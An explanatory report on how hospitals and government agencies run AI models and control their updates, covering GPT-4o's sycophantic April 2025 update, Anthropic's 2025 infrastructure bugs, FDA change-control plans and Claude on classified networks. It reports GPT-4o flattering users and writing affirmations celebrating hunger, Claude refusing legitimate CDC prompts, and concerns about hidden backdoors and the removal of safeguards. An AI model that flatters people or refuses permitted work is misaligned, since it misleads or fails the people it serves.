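# Running AI models on-premise or through a vendor: safety and update control in hospitals and government

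## Where a model runs and who controls it

Hospitals, ministries and defence agencies use large language models, AI systems that read and write text, to summarise patient records, draft letters, translate documents and search archives. Some send requests over a network to a model on the maker's machines. Others run a model on machines they control, which is called on-premise or local, and there are options in between. Privacy is a common reason for keeping a model in-house. *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that sending patient data to outside servers may conflict with a hospital's security policies and with privacy law such as the US statute HIPAA. The choice also determines who can correct a model that makes dangerous mistakes, who can change or withdraw it, and who is in a position to notice problems.

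### The parts of a deployed model

Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has this file can run the model with serving software, such as vLLM, SGLang or Ollama, which loads the weights onto graphics processors (GPUs) and answers requests. Those requests come from an application, such as a button in a hospital's record system. The application gathers the patient's notes, puts a system prompt in front of them (standing instructions such as "summarise these notes for the next doctor on shift") and sends the combined text to the serving software.

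One set of weights can support several services. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital server on which patient triage, pre-consultation assessment, diagnostic support and record writing share a single base model. Each service adds its own small set of weights through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Where a layer of the base model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes h = Wx + BAx. The hospital keeps W fixed and trains only A and B, which together hold far fewer numbers than W, so it can retrain the record writer without changing the triage service.

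Developers train some safeguards, the measures that keep a model from producing harmful output, into the model's weights. They show the model good answers, reward the answers that human raters prefer, and train it against known attacks until it refuses, for example, to explain how to build a bomb. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes these safeguards as "baked into the model parameters", so a copy of the model's file includes them.

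Other safeguards run outside the model. The main one is the classifier, a smaller, separate model that screens requests or answers and that its operator can update without changing the main model. Operators also monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Neither kind of safeguard reliably stops a determined attacker, and people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are requests written to get a model past its safeguards. Someone who holds the weights can get past them more easily, by training away the refusals and not running the classifier.

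### Four arrangements

In a vendor-hosted service, the model runs on its maker's or a cloud company's machines, and the institution sends requests to it. A dedicated government or hospital cloud is also vendor-hosted. The cloud company reserves part of its data centres for these customers, with stricter access rules and separate contract terms, but still administers the machines.

A sealed enclave is a closed network in a cloud or data centre. A vendor delivers a model into the enclave and cannot reach the model afterwards. Some enclaves are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to any outside network. The model remains closed, so the customer may use the weights but may not publish or alter them.

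The fourth arrangement uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. The institution puts the weights on its own servers and can keep using the model without further permission as long as it follows the licence.

| | Vendor-hosted service | Dedicated government or hospital cloud | Closed model in a sealed enclave | Open-weight model on-premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Vendor or its cloud company | Vendor or cloud company | Enclave's operator holds a copy under the vendor's licence | Institution, like anyone else who downloads them |
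| Who switches versions? | Vendor; the institution can sometimes delay | Vendor or cloud company, within the contract | Enclave's operator, from the versions the vendor delivers | Institution |
| Who runs the classifiers? | Vendor; the institution can add its own | Vendor or cloud company; the institution can add its own | Enclave's operator, if the vendor delivered any | Institution, if it runs any |
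| Who sees the prompts? | Institution, and the vendor as far as the contract allows | Institution, and the cloud company as far as the contract allows | Institution and the enclave's operator | Institution |
| Who patches the servers? | Vendor or cloud company | Cloud company | Enclave's operator | Institution |

The outer columns match the division in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Under that division, a customer who uses a closed model over the network controls the prompt, the context and any checks around the call, but not the weights, the updates or what the provider logs. A user of open weights controls everything after the download, including whether to remove safeguards, but must handle patches alone. Real deployments don't always fit one column. For example, a ministry can run an open-weight model on rented cloud machines, where it chooses the version and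 the cloud company patches the hardware's operating software.

An institution can have a financial reason to run models on its own server. Zhang and colleagues consider a mid-sized hospital that handles 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day. They estimate that this would cost $900,000 a year at the prices for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared with a one-time $150,000 for a server with four GPUs. The gap is probably narrower in practice, because the estimate leaves out staff and electricity and compares the price of a large commercial model with that of a server intended for much smaller models, of 7 to 30 billion parameters.

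On-premise AI is still a minority choice. In June 2026 Wakefield Research asked 1,500 data and infrastructure specialists, at companies with at least 250 employees (1,000 in most countries), where their AI models run when answering requests. Cloudera's *The Great AI Re-Architecture* reports that 8% said on-premise, 22% private cloud, 30% public cloud and 31% a hybrid of these. Cloudera commissioned the survey and sells software for hybrid systems, so its finding that 66% had moved some AI work out of the public cloud within a year deserves some caution. According to Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026), Cloudera rejected the idea that this showed public cloud failing.

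AI spending shows the same pattern. Fernandez (2026), writing for the market-research firm IDC in *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025*, put the share of spending on cloud and shared facilities at over 86%, leaving less than 14% for organisations' own. These figures include the giant data centres where companies train models, so they understate how many institutions run small models locally. Ordinary computing has moved off site much more slowly. Dubie, reporting on the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, says 44% of IT workloads are still in organisations' own data centres. All these numbers describe organisations in general, and hospitals and ministries may differ a good deal.

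### What counts as an update

An ordinary software patch changes particular lines of code to close a known flaw and leaves the rest as it was. Testers can check that the flaw is gone, and an administrator can restore the old version if something else breaks. The software that serves a model receives patches of this kind, as do the operating system and drivers beneath it.

Further training to correct a fault changes numbers throughout a model's weights, and nobody can identify the ones that caused the fault. The developer can only compare test scores from before and after the training. A correction to one behaviour may alter another that nobody thought to test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even developers often find it difficult to predict how a model will behave, and benchmark results do not reliably predict performance in use. An institution that accepts new weights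 to fix one fault is in effect adopting a new model, and should validate it again. Corrections to Anthropic's model Claude reached US classified networks as whole replacement models.

A change to a system prompt or classifier is small, quick to install and easy to reverse, like a software patch, but it leaves the fault in the model's weights. An added instruction makes the right behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A classifier stops some bad answers, misses others and blocks a few good ones. Programmers can't tell from reading the change whether the problem is gone. Vendors may still want to control these changes themselves, as OpenAI did in its cloud-only agreement with the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since September 2025), under which OpenAI updates the classifiers.

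Institutions can protect themselves from unwelcome changes by version pinning, which means fixing the exact model version in use until they decide to change it. Pinning also holds back improvements. Institutions also need to guard the power to pin, switch or roll back versions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists insiders with access to model versions, prompts and logs among the possible attackers, alongside outsiders who send malicious requests.

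### A summary that leaves out the allergies

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise each patient's notes for the next doctor, and the summaries begin to omit drug allergies. A doctor who relies on the summary could prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

Omission is a realistic fault in AI-written chart summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 such summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations, meaning statements that the record does not support. Omissions are also harder to detect. A reader can check a false statement against the chart, but to find an omission, the reader has to go back through the whole record and decide what belonged in the summary. Safeguards don't help here, because a classifier built to catch dangerous requests isn't designed to flag a summary with one line missing.

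In a small study in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed AI summaries of benchmark documents. Without software to point out gaps, they found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. Three people are too few for a meaningful average, but a hospital cannot assume that its own reviewers would do as well as the best of them.

Automatic checks can help find omissions. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from the notes a clinician would carry into the summary. A language model then checks whether the AI's summary covers the 100 likeliest sentences. Across 25 admissions, at least one of two physicians confirmed that an average of 5.6 of the top ten candidates per summary were meaningful omissions. The check costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. Because the detector learned from clinicians' past habits, it would catch the missing allergies only if the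 hospital's clinicians used to write allergies into that part of the discharge summary. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the coverage check, so a hospital without outside connections would also need a local model for that step.

Once someone notices that a model's output has changed, the hospital needs to find the cause, because each cause needs a different fix. A file of weights does not change by itself. If a summariser stops listing allergies, the vendor may have switched the version, somebody may have edited the system prompt, the serving software may have started cutting off long inputs, or the wards may have adopted a new note template that puts allergies in an unfamiliar place.

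With a vendor-hosted service, doctors at this hospital and at fifty others may notice a fault, and the vendor receives all their complaints. If a new version is to blame, the vendor can restore the old one for every customer, possibly within hours. Meanwhile, the hospital can add a line to its own prompt the same afternoon, but it cannot inspect what the vendor changed or make the vendor act faster. If only this hospital's template triggers the fault, the vendor may never act, and the hospital will have to rely on the added line.

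A dedicated hospital cloud works in much the same way, but fixing a fault takes more steps. Fewer customers share the service, so it takes longer to spot a pattern in their complaints. Contract terms may bar the vendor's engineers from reading the prompts, so the hospital has to reproduce the fault with made-up patient records. The cloud company may then have to wait for security approval before it can install a corrected version.

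The vendor can't see anything inside a sealed enclave. Local staff have to notice the omission and describe it to the vendor without sending patient records. The vendor then prepares a new version, and the enclave's operator brings it in, tests it and approves it, which could easily take weeks. Until then, the staff can go back to an earlier version, if they kept one, or edit the system prompt, if the product allows it.

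A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has to fix faults itself, and it has the tools to do so. Its engineers can compare logs from before and after the fault appeared, undo a prompt edit, roll back the serving software or train a LoRA add-on. A capable engineer might fix a bad prompt in an hour, but many hospitals do not have one, and nobody outside will alert them to a problem. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* notes that drift, the gradual decline in a model's performance as patients and documentation styles change, can go unnoticed for longer in isolated deployments without central monitoring. The model's developer may publish better weights but cannot install them on the hospital's servers.

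*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes how the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels decided to host its medical AI on site because vendor services did not allow the customisation and validation it wanted. The hospital bought a server with eight GPUs, which can run very large open models such as DeepSeek V3 but can retrain only small and medium-sized ones. It would therefore probably have to handle a fault in the largest model by changing the prompt or switching models. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* covers a German university hospital with 322 users of its local model. It reports that running the system takes expensive hardware and skilled engineering, and that a single hospital cannot match the server capacity of a company like OpenAI.

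Under all four arrangements, a hospital that controls the application can repair the problem by having the application copy the allergy list directly from the patient's record to the top of every summary, without using a model. This is an ordinary software change, and a careful hospital would make it before the first summary went out.

### Five questions for any deployment

The allergy example is mainly about repair and detection, but an institution also has to consider theft, withdrawal and obsolescence. Five questions cover these issues.

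- Patching: who can correct a fault, by which kind of update, and how long does the correction take to reach the machines in use?
- Version control: who decides when the model changes or disappears, and can the institution pin a version or go back to an old one?
- Monitoring: who can see the prompts and answers, and does anybody actually look? A local model moves this duty in-house along with the data. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) points out that chat histories, prompts and server logs become the hospital's own assets, which need access controls and rules on how long to keep them.
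- Weight security: how well does whoever holds the weights protect them against theft and tampering? Theft matters most for closed models. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, but an attacker could slip a hospital an altered copy, which is why Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend cryptographically signed files.
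- Lag: by how much time does the model in use trail the best available one? Developers release new models constantly, so a copy that nobody replaces falls further behind every month.

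## GPT-4o's April 2025 update and the pinning of hosted versions

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to replace the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and by the end of Friday everyone had the new version. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In a later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

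### How the update passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI trains each new version of a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives scores on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

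An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an answer's total score is a weighted sum of the main signal's rating and a rating from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. An honest answer gets 0.9 from the main signal and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for user feedback, the honest answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.64. With weights of 0.5 each, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. A developer can therefore reverse what a model learns without removing any of the old signals.

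Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users seeking harmful help, so a model that flattered an ordinary person in distress could pass them. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that had pushed the model towards flattery in training.

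Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could support their concern, and it released the update because the user data looked good. It has since said that faults such as deception, hallucination and unreliability can block a launch even when the measurements look good.

OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By then it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same model name. A hospital that approved ChatGPT for drafting letters in the summer of 2024 was using a noticeably different model by the following spring, possibly without knowing it.

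### Four days to a fix

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from the weekend's early usage data that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, and neither change required anyone outside the company to install anything.

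OpenAI controlled updates centrally, so it could give half a billion people a worse version of GPT-4o in two days and withdraw it from all of them in one day. A hospital running its own copy of a model could have avoided the bad update by not installing it, but if it had installed the update, its own staff would have had to undo it.

OpenAI rolled the update back quickly partly because it still had the old version and partly because the fault was easy to notice. The model flattered people in ordinary conversations, and they complained publicly. If a model began omitting allergies from one patient summary in fifty, users would rarely complain and might well rate the shorter summaries highly.

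### Snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

Institutions that build their own applications have more protection from model changes than people who use ChatGPT. Their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and each request names a model. A name with a date in it, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, refers to one fixed version, called a snapshot. A name without a date, such as gpt-4o, is usually an alias for a snapshot that the vendor chooses and can change.

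Pinning a model on a hosted service means putting its dated name in the application's settings. ChatGPT users could not do this with GPT-4o. OpenAI offered developers an alias that followed the ChatGPT version, chatgpt-4o-latest, but it had no dated snapshot to pin, and in November 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the alias the following February. A name's form does not always show whether the model is fixed. Anthropic lists the models it has released since early 2026 each under a single undated name, such as claude-opus-5-5, so a careful customer should ask whether anything behind the name can change.

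A pin lasts only as long as the vendor keeps the snapshot running. Vendors retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones, and requests to an old model fail from its retirement date. Vendors usually retire the alias at the same time.

The notice that customers get varies by vendor. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for models marked as previews. It reserves the right to move faster when safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models, whereas an earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* gave at least six months. The vendors' schedules in early December 2026 included these retirements:

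| Pinned model | Notice given | Shutdown | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025 snapshot) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 snapshot) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025 snapshot) | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025 snapshot) | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |

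OpenAI gave three months' notice of GPT-4o's shutdown, half of what its general policy would suggest, and did not give a reason in its schedule. GPT-4.1 got the same notice. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep a model after its shutdown date, which a large hospital group might find worth the money.

Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each current model, normally a year after release. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that date passed in October 2026. The model is still running, but Anthropic could now retire it at any time with 60 days' notice. Institutions that buy Claude through a cloud company may face other dates, because Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version have their own schedules. Anthropic advises customers on any cloud platform to look up the dates themselves rather than rely on an email.

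Sixty days is not long for a hospital to switch models, because staff have to collect test cases, run them through both models, have clinicians compare the answers, adjust the prompt and train the wards on anything that has changed. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against both models before they switch. The application may also need rewriting. For example, many developers set the temperature parameter to zero to make a model's answers more repeatable, but Anthropic's newer models accept only the default setting, and the October 2026 version of its API removes the parameter.

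If a hospital has fine-tuned a model through OpenAI, by training it further on the hospital's own examples, the customised version becomes unavailable when OpenAI retires the base model. The hospital cannot count on making another, because OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning service on 6 January 2027.

An institution that holds the weights faces none of these deadlines. Institutions can also lose a hosted model in a less orderly way than retirement, as when US civilian agencies lost access to Claude through a government order in 2026.

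### What a pin leaves open

Pinning a model keeps its weights the same, but not the machines, compilers and routing software that run it. In August 2025, three faults in these systems made Claude's answers worse while the model names stayed the same. Anthropic explained the faults in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software started mistakenly sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If a user's first message went to the wrong server, the follow-ups probably did too. Anthropic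 corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the correction on 18 September.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, began to corrupt some answers, putting Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English text and obvious errors in code. The problem affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault was harder to find. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, discards the unlikely ones and draws from the rest. In late August, Anthropic rewrote the code for this step and removed an old workaround that had been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the TPUs. The bug sometimes dropped the most likely word. For example, a model completing "allergic to" in a summary might give penicillin 95%, latex 3% and aspirin 1%. If the bug dropped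 penicillin, the summary would name latex or aspirin and still read normally. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic undid the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

Anthropic needed a month to correct a fault that began on 5 August, while OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's sycophancy in four days. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Each fault produced different symptoms on different machines, so users' complaints suggested several different causes. Privacy protections also slowed the search. Anthropic explained that its engineers have limited access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported (quoted in Willison, 2025).

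The effects of the bugs depended on the platform as well as the model. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud. Neither platform had the corrupted characters or the dropped words. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who wondered whether that flexibility was worth the trouble. It also quotes a reader who was struck that Anthropic apparently lacked basic automated tests for the compiler bug. Anthropic has since promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service.

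Complaints about Claude returned in the spring of 2026, this time because of changes to a product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three decisions:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
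- On 16 April, it told the model in the system prompt to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the prompt change. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of software tests had all missed the 26 March bug. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time Anthropic explained all this, some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

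None of the three changes affected customers who called the same models through the API. An institution that writes its own system prompt and chooses its own settings is protected from this kind of change. An institution that buys a finished product, such as a note-writing assistant, usually isn't protected, because the vendor can rewrite the prompt or switch models unless the contract forbids it.

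### Checking for changes from outside

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou made the first well-known measurement of changes in model behavior between versions by putting the same questions to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released three months apart. A hospital can do something similar by testing its system every night on a fixed set of made-up patient notes and comparing the answers with those from the day it approved the system.

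The size of the test set determines how likely such a check is to find a fault. If a fault affects a share p of requests, independently of one another, the chance that n test requests include at least one affected request is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the Sonnet 4 routing error's peak of 16%, 20 test requests would have had about a 97% chance of including one. When the error affected 0.8% of requests, 100 test requests would have had only a 55% chance, and the hospital would have needed about 373 to reach 95%. These figures are optimistic because a misrouted request did not always produce a bad answer, and because with sticky routing a test run as one long session might have missed the fault entirely or hit it every time.

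Nightly tests usually catch a switched model or an edited prompt, because these changes affect every request, but they often miss rare faults. To find those, a hospital needs clinicians who report odd answers, and logs of the time, model name and full prompt so the vendor can investigate.

### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

In the United States, some medical software counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise it. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. This is awkward for AI, which manufacturers may want to retrain often. A December 2022 law therefore allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes future changes that the manufacturer can make without a new application. According to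 the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the device must remain safe and effective.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three documents. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make and how the device should perform afterwards. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with the criteria for passing fixed beforehand. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The guidance is not legally binding, and its current version dates from August 2025.

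If a change is in the plan and passes the protocol, the manufacturer records and releases it. If a significant change is not in the plan, or the manufacturer departs from the protocol, the change probably needs a new application, and releasing it without one can make the device illegal to sell. The FDA also wants manufacturers to tell users in the labelling that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance.

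Few manufacturers have taken this route so far. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Louis and colleagues found approved plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025.

A device built on a hosted model would fit the scheme only with some effort. For example, a company might sell hospitals a program that uses a vendor's model to spot urgent findings in radiology reports. Its plan might cover one kind of change, replacing that model with a newer one from the same vendor. The company would have to call a dated snapshot, because the vendor could change the model behind an alias before the company had run its protocol. When the vendor announced the snapshot's retirement, the company would test the replacement on reports it had never used for training or tuning, preferably from several hospitals, and check the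 results for different groups of patients. If the replacement passed, the company would switch, update the labelling and tell the hospitals. If it failed, the company would have to find another model or file a new application, possibly with fewer than 60 days before the old model was shut down.

It is unclear whether the FDA would accept such a plan. The agency asks companies to describe specific, planned changes, but the company cannot describe the training data or design of a model that its vendor has not yet built. The company can only promise a level of performance and a way of measuring it.

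The FDA raised this problem in August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and the agency took comments on it until 19 October. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), one of its 26 questions is how to handle model changes initiated by the vendor rather than the device's manufacturer. One possibility is to repeat the tests the device passed before approval on the modified version, perhaps under a change control plan. Another is a voluntary, confidential file in which a model's developer would share technical details with the FDA and commit to giving notice of updates, though the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose. Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice to device makers, tells them to negotiate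 pinning and notice of changes with their vendors now.

Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules require a manufacturer to verify a device again after release when it changes the design, but a generative model's performance can drift without any such change. During Claude's faults of August 2025, a manufacturer that had pinned Sonnet 4 and altered nothing would have had no design change to trigger new tests, even as some of the model's answers got worse. Lenz thinks change control plans could help, though the quality rules may need updating too. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which Lenz says its device centre has been reluctant to do in practice.

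Manufacturers can also limit what the model decides. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that, as Innolitics describes it, uses a language model for the conversation with the patient and a fixed protocol for the decisions behind it. A change in the hosted model could still cause such a product to misinterpret what a patient says, but it could not change the protocol.

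## Claude on US classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. After Anthropic delivers a model to their classified networks, the company can't see how people use the model or change it. Much of how this works is public because Anthropic and the Department of War spent most of 2026 in court over whether the company was a national security risk. Two rulings give the fullest account. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), federal trial judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled for the government in a parallel case on 25 September.

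### How a model gets onto the network

Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security work. Department staff access the models through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's role in the deployment ends when it delivers a model to the Department or to one of the Department's main contractors.

The cloud provider and the Department then run acceptance tests on each new version, covering its security and behaviour. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Nobody may use the version in operations until it passes. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

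The Department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 the Department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Before March 2026, the Department had not recorded any supply chain risk from Anthropic.

Almost everything public about the deployment comes from sworn statements by Anthropic staff, chiefly Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector. The government offered no evidence against these statements and relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own arguments. The statements are therefore good evidence of who can access the model, but weaker evidence of how thorough the tests are, because Anthropic does not run them.

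### What Anthropic can do after delivery

A copy of Claude does not change after delivery. Anthropic cannot access it, modify it or shut it down, and cannot read the prompts that military users type. To correct a fault in the weights, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement rather than send a small patch, and the new model has to pass the same tests as the old one before anyone can use it.

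This protects the Department from the kind of change that reached ChatGPT users in April 2025. It does not guarantee identical answers, because the software and chips that run the model can still introduce errors, as they did on Anthropic's own service in August 2025. On a classified network, the operator would have to find such an error without Anthropic's engineers inspecting the servers.

Claude keeps only part of its usual protection on classified networks. The effects of its training remain because they are in the weights. On the commercial service, Anthropic also runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for prompts. The monitor cannot block anything or affect the model's answers, and Anthropic cannot read the scores, so they are useful only if someone inside the network looks at them.

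The customer also agrees to a usage policy, which lists prohibited uses of Claude. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the policy on a classified network and cannot directly see whether the Department follows it. If the Department broke the agreement, Anthropic would probably learn of it from a whistleblower or the press.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. When Anthropic heard about this, it worked with its partners and the government to allow the uses the agency needed. Anthropic has less contact with Claude Gov customers, so it would have depended on the customer to describe the refusals, possibly without seeing any real prompts.

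### Two limits and an ultimatum

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Department asked Anthropic to drop the remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human involvement.

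Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits partly on technical grounds. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law had not anticipated.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. On 24 February, he gave Amodei three days to accept it, or the Department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work. Hegseth also said the Department could instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

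Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency, including civilian ones, to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The formal decision followed on 3 March, under two statutes. The Department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

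### The government's technical case

Michael had set out the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Its main claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Department had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic had no means of doing that, and by the summer the government's lawyers had stopped defending the claim. They still had a serious argument, based on what Anthropic does before it delivers a model.

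Michael called Claude "a black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. With ordinary software, the Department can ask for the source code and have its engineers read it, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, so the Department has to infer what a model will do from its answers to test prompts. Judge Neomi Rao, one of the three appeals judges, called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable".

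Tests can only sample a model's behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of triggering the misbehaviour. A developer who wanted to hide something could make the trigger rarer. Tests can also miss accidental faults. In April 2025, OpenAI's own testers let a sycophantic version of GPT-4o through, though they knew far more about the model than any customer.

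Anthropic also influences what Claude will do through training, before the model reaches a classified network. The D.C. Circuit describes how the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written constitution of broader principles. If Anthropic trained a new version not to help with some kind of targeting, that version could refuse a request months later without any further action by Anthropic. Sealing the network would make this worse for the Department, because it could not get a correction the same day. The government told Judge Lin that Anthropic could change a model "preemptively and surreptitiously" in this way, regardless of what the contract allowed.

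Michael's memo also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic does not introduce new data into a copy it has delivered, so that copy would not degrade in this way. The word better describes two other problems. A fixed model may do worse as the world changes, for instance when an enemy starts using equipment developed after the model's training ended. Each replacement may also behave differently from the version before it. The Department would have to check for both problems repeatedly.

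The Department cannot avoid the second problem by keeping an old version for years. Katsas remarked at the May hearing that AI would be totally different in three months. If the Department stayed with its current copy of Claude, it would soon have a worse model than its rivals, who might be using open-weight models. To keep up, it has to accept new versions from Anthropic. Anthropic therefore keeps some influence even though it cannot change the version in use, and it could also stop delivering new ones.

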